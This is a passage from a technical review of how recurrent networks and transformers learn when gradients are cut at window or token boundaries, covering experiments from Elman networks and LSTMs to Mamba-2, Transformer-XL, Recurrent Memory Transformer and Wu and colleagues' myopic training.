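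The gain comes from the predictions in the middle of the string. Suppose that at some point in the clause, X follows with probability 0.8 after an initial T and 0.5 after an initial P, and that the two cases are equally common. A network that has lost the first letter does best by predicting 0.65 in both cases. One that still has it can predict 0.8 and 0.5, which lowers the average squared error on that output by 0.15², or 0.0225. This reduction is small, but it occurs at that step, so the one-step gradient pushes the weights toward keeping a trace of the first letter. Because the same weights act at every step, the trace can also survive parts of the clause where it doesn't improve predictions.

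The asymmetrical training strings were a little shorter, averaging 5.8 letters, which may have helped. But *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) reports an earlier version of the experiment that supports the same conclusion. Its strings averaged 7 letters, and the network trained on 2.4 million letters, less than half the number in the later symmetrical run.

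| Experiment | Odds inside the clause during training | Hits | Errors | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Same after T and P | No preference for the correct letter | – | – |
| 1989 | Different after T and P | 66.9% | 11.3% | 21.8% |
| 1991 | Same after T and P | 75% | 6.3% | 18.7% |
| 1991 | Different after T and P | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Different odds helped in both years, but the absolute scores varied a lot between the two set-ups. In 1989, even the network trained with different odds fell to chance when the clause reached seven letters.

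Information crosses a clause much more reliably when it is also useful inside the clause, but it can cross without being useful there. In the symmetrical version, the first letter had no use inside the clauses and still often got through, as the 75% hits show. A later handbook chapter, *The Simple Recurrent Network*, therefore overstates the lesson when it says that information crosses the clause only if it is also of some relevance within it.

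Servan-Schreiber and colleagues argue that in natural language, earlier information is usually useful even before the word that depends on it arrives. In "The dogs that chased the cat are very playful", the verb "are" depends on the plural "dogs". The plural also affects what a reader should expect between the two words, because a pack of dogs and a single dog tend to chase different things.

### How identical targets erase information

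Training can also destroy a trace that an untrained network would have kept. The simplest case in the 1991 paper has two strings. One begins and ends with T, the other with P, and both have the same run of S's in between. Every prediction before the last is the same in both strings, but to get the last letter right, the network's state at each S has to differ between them.

If the difference between the two states affects the output during the run, it causes an error, because the targets are identical. Training can reduce this error to zero by weakening the output weights that respond to the difference. It can also change the weights that produce the state so that the two states become more alike, which erases the memory of the first letter. In a full gradient, the last letter would oppose this change, but it doesn't affect the one-step gradients computed during the run of S's.

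More training can therefore make the total error worse. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues report that the error sometimes rose sharply after first falling, as the network got better at predicting the S's and lost the difference it needed at the end. They found that low learning rates and many hidden units reduce the problem.

Extra units help small differences persist, because a larger untrained network takes longer to settle and its training puts less pressure on each unit to take a particular value. With 15 hidden units, the network did solve the two-string problem, after about 10,000 passes and a very long plateau in the error. A further experiment used networks of 7, 15, 30 and 120 units and gaps of 2, 4, 6 and 12 letters. Larger networks learned faster, and size mattered most when the gap was long. At every size, training time grew exponentially with the gap.

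Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, offer a more recent theory of when states merge. They studied networks that read a string of bits and output whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Early in training, a network gives almost every string its own state. Later, many of those states become identical, and the network begins to answer correctly on strings far longer than any in training. They tested lengths up to 10,000.

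Their explanation is that if two nearby states require the same output and the first already gives it, moving the second closer to the first is often the quickest way to reduce the second's error. In their model, two states can merge only if they require the same outputs after every possible continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged in their experiment met this condition. The model also predicts that merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights.

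Merging is useful in this task because the network needs to track only whether the count is odd or even. But the model assumes that errors on later outputs can affect the earlier state. If the gradient stops after one step, probably only the next target keeps states distinct, so they can merge even when correct outputs in a later window depend on the difference between them. Van Rossem and Saxe did not test truncation, but such merging would explain the erasure in the 1991 experiments.

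### Adding a local reason to remember

If early information doesn't help with a task inside the window, an extra loss can make it useful there. In *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*, Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs (recurrent networks with cells for holding values over many steps) to classify images after reading them one pixel at a time. At a random point in each sequence, they copied the LSTM's state into a second network, which was trained to reconstruct a stretch of earlier pixels or predict the pixels that followed. The error on this extra task also trained the LSTM.

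Training used only the extra losses for the first 100 passes through the data, then added the classification loss. In the truncated runs, gradients from both kinds of loss went back at most 300 steps. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs that become sequences of 1,024 steps. Both have ten classes, so chance accuracy is about 10%.

| Training | MNIST | MNIST, pixels shuffled | CIFAR-10 |
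|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 98.3% | 89.4% | 58.8% |
| 300-step gradient | 11.3% | 88.8% | 49.0% |
| 300-step gradient, with reconstruction | 96.4% | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| 300-step gradient, with prediction | 95.4% | 92.5% | 64.7% |
| Full gradient, with reconstruction | 98.4% | 95.2% | 72.2% |

With truncated backpropagation alone, the network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST was close to chance. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the blank pixels near the end of each image, which made up most of the pixels the gradient could reach. Shuffling the pixels in the same order for every image spreads the digit over the whole sequence. The network trained with truncation then did nearly as well as the one trained with full backpropagation, perhaps because the last 300 pixels held enough of the digit to classify it.

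The MNIST results are also the clearest evidence that the extra losses make up for missing credit. Reconstruction added 85 points there with the truncated gradient, but only 0.1 with the full gradient. On CIFAR-10, it added about 17 points with the truncated gradient and about 13 with the full one, so most of that gain probably has little to do with truncation.

In the most extreme test, the classification loss trained only the layers that read the LSTM's final state, and the extra loss alone trained the LSTM. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 37.7% with reconstruction and 34.9% with prediction. Splitting the reconstruction into 20 stretches of 30 pixels raised accuracy to 41.6%, even though gradients from the extra loss then went back only 30 steps. Because a photograph has informative pixels throughout, we can't tell from this score how much the network remembered from the start of the sequence.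 But the result shows that classification layers can make good use of an LSTM state even when the classification loss hasn't trained the LSTM.

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) trains a recurrent network's memory entirely through local targets. One transformer reads the sequence up to some point and compresses it into a list of numbers, and a second transformer uses the list to predict what follows. These lists serve as targets for the recurrent network, which learns to turn the memory at one step and the next input into the memory at the following step, so its gradient never has to pass back through a chain of states.

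One of the paper's experiments tests whether prediction can be too local. The network had to retrieve a symbol that appeared much earlier in the sequence. In one version, a stop-gradient kept the recurrent network's errors from affecting the compressed memory. The method then worked only if the predictions extended far enough ahead to include the moment of retrieval. With shorter predictions, no training signal favored keeping the symbol in an early memory.

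Without the stop-gradient, the network solved the task even when the transformer predicted only one step ahead. The last memory had to contain the symbol because the answer came next. The memory before it also had to contain the symbol, since training required each memory to be predictable from the previous one and the new input. Over many updates, this requirement spread back to the start of the sequence. The paper infers that a gap of T steps needs at least T updates. In this version, credit reaches the early memories even though no single gradient goes all the way back.

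### Why the original LSTM is not a full cut

The paper that introduced the LSTM also used a truncated gradient, but the truncation was of a different kind. Because of that difference, its networks' ability to learn dependencies of more than 1,000 steps is not strong evidence that a network can learn to store information without credit.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, built the network around memory cells with the update

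s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

where s is the cell's content, g is a candidate value to add, and i is an input gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it gets in. A second gate controls how much of the content the rest of the network receives. The old content enters the sum with a weight of exactly 1, so the sensitivity of a late loss to the cell's content neither shrinks nor grows as it passes back along this route. In the two-parameter example, it would be as if a were fixed at 1: the gradient for b would then be 1 at any distance.

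The truncation in "Long Short-Term Memory" stops an error when it leaves the cell. An error that reaches the inputs of a cell or gate changes the weights on those inputs and goes no further, but an error inside the cell can travel back indefinitely. A loss at step 1,000 can therefore adjust the weights that decided what the cell stored at step 1. The method drops the indirect routes, which leave one cell and pass through other units.

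The difference shows up on the embedded Reber grammar, a task like the strings with matching first and last letters. The LSTM failed in only 2 of 150 runs, while Hochreiter and Schmidhuber list a success rate of 0% for Elman networks, based on the 1989 experiments. The LSTM's cells and gates also differ from an Elman network in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient.

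Truncated BPTT, by contrast, puts a stop-gradient on everything that crosses the window boundary, including cell contents, so even a cell that preserves the gradient perfectly can't carry it back into an earlier window. The networks that scored 11.3% on MNIST were also LSTMs.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expected their truncated method to do poorly when a network had to report whether two widely separated bits differed. Storing only one of the bits does not reduce the expected error, so training has no easier first step to build on. Jaeger's random networks solved a version of this problem over 1,000 steps, presumably because their states held traces of both bits without training and only the readout had to learn to combine them.

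### Conditions for learning past the window

A later window may need early information even when its loss cannot train the steps that stored it. The network can use that information only if it survives until the later window. Random weights may preserve it for a few steps, and careful tuning can extend this to thousands. The weights that read the inherited state must also be trained on a loss in the later window, as Jaeger's readout was.

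In between, training on other targets can erase the information unless it is useful inside each window it crosses. The task can make it useful, as in the asymmetrical grammar, or an added loss can. A network may retain the information over a short gap without such a use, as the 75% score suggests, but the risk of erasure grows with the length of the gap and is greater in a small network.

Elman's stream of bits is an easy case by these standards. The network had no immediate use for the first bit of each group, but it had to retain the bit for only one step before it became useful, and even an untrained network can usually hold a trace for that long. The error on the third bit could then train the network to use that trace.

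## Learning to use a state inherited from an earlier window

The gradient from a later window trains the network to use the inherited state, but it does not reach the earlier steps that produced that state. Because the network uses the same weights to read and write its state, this training also changes what it will write in future.

### Ignoring an inherited state or using it

The second window of the two-parameter example can teach two opposite lessons. Its result is h(4) = a²c, where c is the inherited value and a is the fraction of the state kept at each step. Suppose that c is +1 or −1 with equal probability and that the target at step 4 is y. The slope of the loss ½(a²c − y)² with respect to a is

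2a³c² − 2acy

If y is unrelated to c, the second term averages to zero. The average slope at a = 0.9 is 1.46, so training lowers a and the network learns to let the inherited value fade. If y always equals c, the slope is 1.46 − 1.80 = −0.34, so training raises a and the network learns to retain the value.

A network that does better on long sequences after training on inherited states may have learned to use the information in them, or only to keep them from degrading its performance.

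### Why recurrent language models fail on long texts

The best evidence on this comes from *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, in which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu study Mamba-2 and related language models. These update their state by

h(t) = A(t) · h(t−1) + B(t) · x(t)

where A(t) sets how much of the old state to keep and B(t) sets what to write. They correspond to a and b in the example, except that the network computes them afresh from each input. Training normally starts from a state of zeros and runs over a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), 2,048 for the published Mamba-2 models.

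The equation allows such a model to read further, but its predictions often collapse when it does. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the problem gets worse with shorter training texts and with more training. A model with 85 million parameters and a 1,024-token window began to fail only after training on more than 7.5 times the text that a common rule recommends for its size.

Their explanation is the *unexplored states hypothesis*. A model that always starts training sequences from a zero state and stops after 2,048 tokens reaches only the states that arise early in a text. With enough training, it overfits to those states and performs badly when a longer text produces others. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the values in the state was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. The repaired version of the model had larger state values at almost every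 position and still worked well, so large values alone do not cause the failure.

### Four starting states

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, starting the training windows from more realistic states should cure it, even if the windows stay short. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu took finished Mamba-2 models and trained them for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of their original training, with one of four starting states:

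- random noise with a fixed spread;
- fitted noise, with a mean and spread matched to the final states in each part of the network;
- the final state of an unrelated text, which they call state passing;
- the final state of the preceding stretch of the same text, which is truncated BPTT.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
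| Fitted noise | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state of an unrelated text | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 |
| Truncated BPTT | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 |

Results improved as the starting states got closer to those the model actually reaches. Fitted noise matches the average and spread of those states but draws each number independently, and the numbers in a state may depend on one another more strongly in larger models. With 500 extra training steps, state passing extended the working range from 2,000 tokens to 128,000.

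In the last two rows of the table, state passing did about as well on perplexity as truncated BPTT, where the inherited state contains the relevant past. In state passing, the state comes from an unrelated text and has no specific information about the present one, so a model can't lower its loss by learning to look things up in it. Much of the gain must therefore come from learning to tolerate inherited states. Perplexity may understate what the model learned from truncated BPTT, since most words in ordinary text are predictable from the few hundred before them. Also, 100 steps is a short time to learn anything subtler.

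The extra training also changed how the models write to their state. After training with state passing, the spread of the state in the 130-million-parameter model stayed roughly constant beyond token 2,048. No gradient had reached the steps that produced the inherited states, so this change came through the shared weights.

### How much old tokens affect the present output

To see what the broken models were doing with the distant past, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu defined a measure called *effective remembrance*. The model predicts the next token twice, once after reading the whole text up to position T and once after starting from zeros at a later position t. The measure is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

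EffRem(t) = ½ Σ |q(v | tokens 0 to T) − q(v | tokens t to T)|

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and q(v | …) is the probability the model assigns to v. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two words given the full text, and 0.5 to each given the shortened text, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A distance of 0 means that dropping the first t tokens doesn't change the prediction, and the maximum is 1.

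On ordinary text, the value should be close to 0 when t is small, because dropping a few words from the distant start should hardly affect the predictions. The 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model had high values at small t when it read 8,192 tokens, so its predictions depended heavily on how the text began. State passing lowered these values.

The measure captures influence, whether or not the influence helps. A model with an excellent memory would score high on a text whose last word depends on its first, but so would a model whose predictions were made worse by the first words. On ordinary text, the drop in score after state passing looks like the first lesson of the two-parameter example, that training on irrelevant states weakens their effect.

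### Retrieval over long distances

A model that forgot everything older than its training window would also have stable perplexity, but it would fail tasks such as BABILong, which hides the facts needed to answer a question in a long text. After state passing or truncated BPTT, a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 model did better than the original at long lengths, and it still performed reasonably at 256,000 tokens. Later fine-tuning on BABILong used 2,048-token texts and neither method, so the benefit survived further ordinary training.

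In the passkey task, the model must repeat a five-digit number that appears somewhere in filler text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used fitted noise for the starting states, because a state left over from another example would have come just after that example's passkey. Models fine-tuned from noisy states on 2,048-token sequences handled texts at least twice as long as models fine-tuned from zero states could, and the 780-million-parameter model retrieved the number perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens.

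In a third test, small models learned to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens and then had to copy sequences of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 0.27 to 0.47 ± 0.11.

So the repaired models use old content, but they need not have learned to do so across a boundary. In the passkey runs, the starting state was noise and never contained a passkey. The models learned to store and retrieve a number within one window, where the gradient covers both operations, and the noise helped them keep doing so from states that would otherwise have been unlike those seen in training. The recurrent networks of the previous section, by contrast, had to preserve information by using it at intermediate steps.

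### Cached states in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, reach earlier content more directly, through an operation called attention. In each layer, every position forms a query, compares it with a key for each earlier position, and averages those positions' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. An ordinary transformer attends only within its current window.

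Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, extended it by saving the previous window's hidden states in every layer and placing them, behind a stop-gradient, in front of the current ones:

keys = [SG(old states), new states] · W

SG is the stop-gradient and W is a weight matrix. The values have the same form. A loss in the current window trains W to extract useful keys from the old states. Dai and colleagues compare this to truncated BPTT, except that their model carries a whole sequence of states across the boundary instead of only the last one. Each layer reads the old states of the layer below, so information can cross one more boundary with each layer. The maximum reach therefore grows with the number of layers times the window length.

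In Dai and colleagues' ablation of Transformer-XL on WikiText-103, a collection of 28,000 Wikipedia articles, the gradient went back only 128 positions during training, but the trained model did best when it could attend to 640. They also estimated how much context models use, defined as the longest context at which further words still bring a worthwhile relative gain. On the hardest tenth of predictions, Transformer-XL used 900 words and an LSTM of similar size used 400. In a smaller Transformer-XL, removing the cached states reduced this context from 700 words to 300.

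Unlike a state from an unrelated text, the cached states hold the actual preceding words, and a reach of 900 words is good evidence that the model learned to use information from them. But part of the gain again does not come from long memory. The One Billion Word benchmark has no long dependencies to learn because its sentences are in random order, yet removing the cached states still raised perplexity from 25.2 to 27.1. This is because windows often begin in the middle of a sentence, and without the cached states the model lacks the words just before.

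### A memory writer with its own loss

Transformer-XL discards its oldest states when the cache is full. The Compressive Transformer (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019, *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*) instead compresses them into fewer vectors, typically one for every two to four old states. A small extra network compresses the states and so determines what information the model keeps from the distant past.

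The prediction loss could train the compression module only by sending gradients through long stretches of later text, so Rae and colleagues gave the module a local loss. When states are compressed, they apply the model's current attention to both the original and the compressed states, and train the module to make the two results match. The module therefore learns to preserve the information the model currently attends to. They also blocked this loss's gradients from reaching the main network, because the gradients prevented that network from learning.

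They compared several writers on enwik8, a sample of Wikipedia scored in bits per character, where lower is better:

| How the writer learns | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| From the prediction loss, through time | 0.996 |
| No learning, averages neighbouring states | 0.982 |
| No learning, keeps the most-used states | 0.980 |
| To reconstruct the old states | 0.984 |
| To reproduce the result of attention | 0.973 |

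The compression network trained with gradients from later predictions did worst, behind even a simple average. This is weaker evidence against training with those gradients than it seems, because Rae and colleagues halved the batch size for that run to fit the longer backward pass into memory, and they extended the pass to only two windows. The enwik8 model they describe adds 256 compressed vectors per window and has room for 1,152, so each vector stays in use for about four and a half windows. With those settings, the gradient would have missed most of the later uses.

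The local loss also has a weakness, because it scores a memory by what the model attends to at the time of compression. If a detail becomes important only later, and the model's attention doesn't yet pick it out, the loss doesn't reward keeping it.

The same experiments revealed that information can also cross window boundaries through the weights. When Rae and colleagues sharply reduced the learning rate in the middle of training, or set it to zero, performance on the training data got much worse for both their model and Transformer-XL. They attribute this to frequent updates, which adapt the weights to a long article while the model works through it. Some of what looks like memory in the state may therefore be in the weights. Updating every four steps instead of every step reduced this dependence on adapting the weights and improved their Transformer-XL from 0.995 to 0.984 bits per character.

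### Letting the gradient cross the boundary

*Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2022) directly tests the effect of cutting the gradient at window boundaries by training the same model with and without the cut. The model is a transformer that passes a few memory vectors from each window to the next. The vectors enter at the start of a window, where the words can attend to them. A second group at the end attends to the whole window, and its outputs become the memory for the next one. Without the cut, the gradient can continue through these vectors into as many as four earlier windows.

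On WikiText-103 with 50-word windows, a model with no memory had a perplexity of 39.05. Adding ten memory vectors reduced it to 30.69 with the gradient cut at every window boundary. Perplexity fell to 27.95 when the gradient reached one window back, 26.62 with two, 26.37 with three and 26.25 with four. About two thirds of the total improvement came without any credit across the boundary, and most of the rest came from letting the gradient reach one window back. All these models trained for the same number of updates, but each update takes more computation when the gradient reaches further back.

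| Memory vectors | Perplexity, gradient cut at the boundary | Perplexity, gradient reaches one window back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.33 | 28.71 |
| 5 | 30.32 | 27.05 |
| 10 | 30.69 | 27.95 |
| 25 | 29.75 | 26.32 |
| 50 | 29.75 | 26.03 |

Models trained with credit across the window boundary did better with one memory vector than models trained without it did with fifty. Fifty vectors are enough to store one for each word of the previous window, so limited memory can't fully explain why the models without credit did worse. Some of these figures come from single runs, and others vary by more than a point between runs, but the gap is about three points at every memory size.

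Memory works even when the gradient is cut between windows, which is surprising because no loss then reaches the contents of the second group of memory vectors. These vectors come after the words in their window, so the words can't attend to them and they affect only later windows. But they pass through the same layers as the words, so weights that learn to gather information for predicting words also gather information into the memory.

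This indirect training can be enough for simple tasks. Bulatov and colleagues had the model read 24 symbols spread over several windows and then reproduce them in the original or reverse order. The gradient didn't cross windows, and the loss covered only the output. The model still solved both tasks almost perfectly, and with nine windows it did far better than Transformer-XL, whose accuracy fell almost to that of a model with no memory. The memory had as many vectors as a window had symbols, and the model had to keep every symbol, so it hardly had to select what to store.

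*UIO-LLMs* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trains a memory writer across much longer texts. It uses two copies of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The first copy, the writer, compresses each 1,000-token window into memory vectors, and the second, the reader, uses all the vectors so far to predict the next window. The reader's weights stay fixed, but its prediction errors pass back through it to the memory vectors and train the writer. In Transformer-XL, by contrast, later losses train how the model reads old states but can't train how it writes them.

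If the writer compresses each window independently, the gradient from a later loss reaches any earlier memory directly, without passing through those in between. A long text still has too many memories to handle, so Li and colleagues keep a random sample of S earlier memories for each window t and multiply their gradients by (t−1)/S. With S = 2, the gradient from the eleventh window reaches each of the ten earlier memories with probability 1/5, at five times its normal strength. Tallec and Ollivier apply the same correction to random cuts.

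In a check on texts of 16 windows with S = 1, the gradient's length averaged 0.68 times that of the full gradient without the correction and 0.99 times with it. This only partly supports the correction, because gradients of equal length can point in different directions. The paper treats a ratio of 1 as meaning that the two gradients are identical.

The trained system makes some use of distant text. At 32-fold compression, its perplexity on books fell from 8.51 with 4,000 tokens of context to 8.28 with 100,000. But its score on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, dropped from 20.1 to 7.6 when compression was reduced from 32-fold to 8-fold, even though the memories then contained more detail. Li and colleagues suspect that the system doesn't use its memories well, and they suggest training the reader too. Passing credit back to the component that writes the memories may be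 of limited help when the reader can't adapt.

*Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a recurrent link that feeds a middle layer's state at each token into the processing of the next token. Running this chain one token at a time would make training very slow, so the method processes the whole text in parallel several times, and each pass uses the states from the one before. The gradient goes back through all the passes. With three passes after the first, both information and credit can travel three tokens along the link during training, while the finished model runs the link through the entire text.

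After training on the same amount of text, models with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.767 bits per byte without the link, 0.752 with the default training and 0.749 with three extra passes. These gains include the effect of two to four times as much computation. In a larger model, with roughly equal training computation, the score improved only from 0.699 to 0.695. The comparisons show that a link trained over a few tokens can keep working over thousands, but they don't isolate the value of the uncut gradient.

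### Detached passes over the same problem

Recursive reasoning models cut the gradient between successive attempts at the same puzzle. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) updates an internal state many times, gives an answer, and computes a loss. It then detaches the state and starts another pass from it, with the same correct answer as the target. Within each pass, the gradient flows only through the last update of each of the model's two modules. The justification is that the state has nearly settled by then, so a one-step gradient approximates the full gradient.

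Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, questioned that assumption and built the Tiny Recursive Model, which carries a detached state from one pass to the next but backpropagates through one complete cycle of updates within each pass. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, this raised accuracy from 56.5% with the one-step gradient to 87.4%, even though gradients still did not flow between passes.

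Cutting the gradient between passes that share a target is probably less harmful than cutting it between windows of text. When the target stays the same, a state that brings the current answer closer to the solution is usually a good starting point for the next pass too. With text, training on one window may teach the network to discard information needed in a later window.

### Stored states that have gone out of date

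In reinforcement learning, a system often stores its experience and trains on pieces of it much later. A recurrent network needs a starting state for each piece, but the state it had when the experience was recorded came from older weights. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in R2D2, a system that learned to play Atari games. They saved the network's state along with the experience, and during training they ran the current network through the first part of each piece only to update that state. Starting from saved states worked better than starting from zeros, and combining them with this warm-up was the most reliable.

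Huang and colleagues found a related mismatch while training their language model by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The model generates its answers one token at a time, but training recomputes their probabilities in parallel, which produces slightly different states. Starting the parallel computation from the saved states, with no gradient through them, raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 12% to 14%, and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts from 41% to 50%.

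## Training transformers without credit from later tokens

Transformer-XL cuts the gradient once per window. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) cut it between every token and the next but still let each position read all earlier ones. They trained matching models with and without the cut, and this comparison is the closest controlled test of what a network fails to learn when later losses can't adjust earlier computation.

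### The argument that attention trains a model to prepare

The blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, which draws on work at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that training leads transformer language models to compute information for later use, even though the loss at each position measures only how well the model predicted the next token. Later positions read the internal states of earlier ones through attention, and ordinary training sends gradients from the later losses back along those connections. The computation at each position therefore adapts both to predict the next token and to produce states that later positions can use. If the two conflict, training favors a slightly worse prediction now when it improves later predictions by more.

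As commenters on the post point out, the two compete only because a network has limited capacity. The argument applies to internal states but not to predictions. In pretraining, the next input is the actual next token of the text regardless of what the model predicted, so a prediction can't affect later losses. Training therefore doesn't reward a model for predicting words that would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

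As evidence of preparation, the post cites research on how models recall facts. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". But training on the next token alone could have produced this behaviour, since the text could continue with "in Paris" and knowing the location might slightly improve the next prediction.

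Wu and colleagues call the two explanations *pre-caching* and *breadcrumbs*. Under pre-caching, the model computes features for later use even if they are irrelevant to the present prediction. Under breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the present prediction also help with later ones, so the model leaves useful information at each position without being trained to do so.

### Splitting the gradient

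To separate the two, imagine that a transformer had its own copy of the parameters at each position, θ(1) at the first, θ(2) at the second and so on. The loss at position j, ℓ(j), depends on θ(1) to θ(j), because position j can read earlier positions but not later ones. In a real transformer all the copies are the same θ, and the gradient of the total loss J adds up their contributions:

∂J/∂θ = Σ ∂ℓ(i)/∂θ(i) + Σ ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i)

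The first sum runs over all positions i and contains the effect of each position's computation on the loss at that position. The second runs over all pairs in which j is later than i and contains the effect of the computation at i on the loss at j. A text with three positions has three terms in each sum, while a text with 64 positions has 64 terms in the first and 2,016 in the second.

*Myopic training* removes the second sum. Wu and colleagues do this by having each position attend to detached copies of the earlier states. A later loss can still train the weights that turn those states into keys and values, as in Transformer-XL, but it can't train the computation that produced the states. As in truncated BPTT, detaching doesn't change the forward pass.

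The *myopia gap* is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model with the same architecture can reach. If the breadcrumbs hypothesis is right, the gap is small.

### Why shared weights need a special definition

A myopic model is easy to define when each position has its own parameters. The first position's parameters minimize the first loss, the second position's parameters minimize the second loss given the first position's parameters, and so on.

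With shared weights, minimizing each position's loss over θ would not give a myopic model. Changing θ also changes the earlier states which that position reads, so the minimization would tune earlier computation for later benefit. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the past fixed. Let f(θ₁, θ₂) be the total loss when each position makes its prediction with θ₂ from states that earlier positions computed with θ₁. A setting θ* is myopic if

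f(θ*, θ*) ≤ f(θ*, θ) for every θ

In other words, if the past came from θ*, no other setting would make better predictions in the present.

Their Theorem 13 gives conditions under which gradient descent without the later-loss terms reaches such a setting, with a suitable step size. The function f must be bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and its slope must not change too abruptly. It must also be *forward-biased*, which roughly means that the loss depends more on the present use of the weights than on their past use.

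A made-up example with one weight shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the best present weight is always 1 plus c times the past weight. Each time training changes the weight, the past weight changes too. If c is 0.5, training settles at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If c is 2, a past weight of 1 makes the best present weight 3. A past weight of 3 then makes it 7, and training never settles.

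Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers because the past affects a prediction only through attention, while the present weights act through every part of the network. But the loss of a real transformer isn't bowl-shaped, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it worked in their experiments.

### A task that requires preparation

They first tested a task in which preparing for later positions should matter a great deal. At each of 64 positions, the model reads a random number x(n) and a flag that tells it which of two answers to give:

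- with probability 1−p, the answer is x(n), the number it has just read;
- with probability p, the answer is sin(10·x(n−1)) + … + sin(10·x(n−10)), a sum over the previous ten numbers.

The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, but it may be part of any of the next ten. A two-layer transformer can therefore solve the task by preparing for later answers, with each position computing the sine of its own number in the first layer. In the second layer, a position that needs the sum reads the last ten sines and adds them. Without this preparation, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute all their sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

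Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 30 million sequences for each value of p. The losses below are divided by p to make them comparable, and always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26.

| Probability p that the answer is the sum | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |

The myopic models did little or no better than answering zero. The ordinary models learned the task even at p = 0.01, where a given sine goes unused about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power).

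To check that the ordinary models prepared the sines, Wu and colleagues used linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a network's internal state with a weighted sum. A number and the sine of ten times that number have almost no linear relationship, so a probe can't compute the sine from the number. Before the first layer, the state at each position correlated only with the current number. After the first layer, it also correlated with the current sine, but not with earlier ones. After the second layer, it correlated with the previous ten sines too. This order is expected from the preparing solution. The states of the myopic model looked more like a crude version of the harder method.

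### Multiplication and filler digits

Preparing for later tokens also helps models multiply. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. Ordinary and myopic training both reached 100% accuracy when each number had four digits or fewer. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, accuracy was 99% with ordinary training and 26% with myopic training.

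In a further test, the experimenters took numbers of at most five digits and padded them with zeros to either five or ten digits. The longer padding gives an ordinary model more positions at which to work on the product, and its accuracy improved. Myopic training doesn't reward a model for using those positions this way, because predicting a filler zero requires no multiplication. For two five-digit numbers, the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% with the shorter padding to 5% with the longer. Wu and colleagues suspect that the longer input also made it harder for the model's attention to find the relevant digits.

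### Ordinary text

The cut hurt performance much less on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. They also trained two models for comparison. The "local myopic" model is trained only for its present predictions and reads its past states from an ordinary model that has already been trained. The "bigram" model can't read earlier positions. The perplexities in the table are calculated from the losses.

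| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30.0 |
| Local myopic | 3.26 | 26.0 |
| Bigram | 5.33 | 206 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, while removing access to earlier positions altogether raises the loss by 2.05. The myopic model therefore keeps about 94% of the benefit of access to earlier positions. Its earlier states still strongly affect later predictions, although no loss from later tokens trained the computation that produced them.

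Comparing the local myopic model with the ordinary one shows how much performance the ordinary model loses by computing features for later tokens. The local myopic model, which doesn't need to compute them, did better by only 0.02, so at this size computing features for the future hardly interferes with computing features for the present. The fully myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a sequence, where there is little earlier text to use, but fell behind as the amount of earlier text grew.

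Ordinary text differs from the sine task because many features that help with the current prediction also help with later ones. Myopic training retains these features, much as the first letter was retained across a clause in the 1991 grammar experiments when it was useful inside the clause. It does not train a network to compute features that are useful only later, such as the sine of the current number. But 64 tokens is a short passage, so the small gap is weak evidence about information that a model would need thousands of tokens later.

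### Larger models

The gap seems to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia open language models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, both with and without the cut. The gap increased with size from 70 million parameters upward, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest models.

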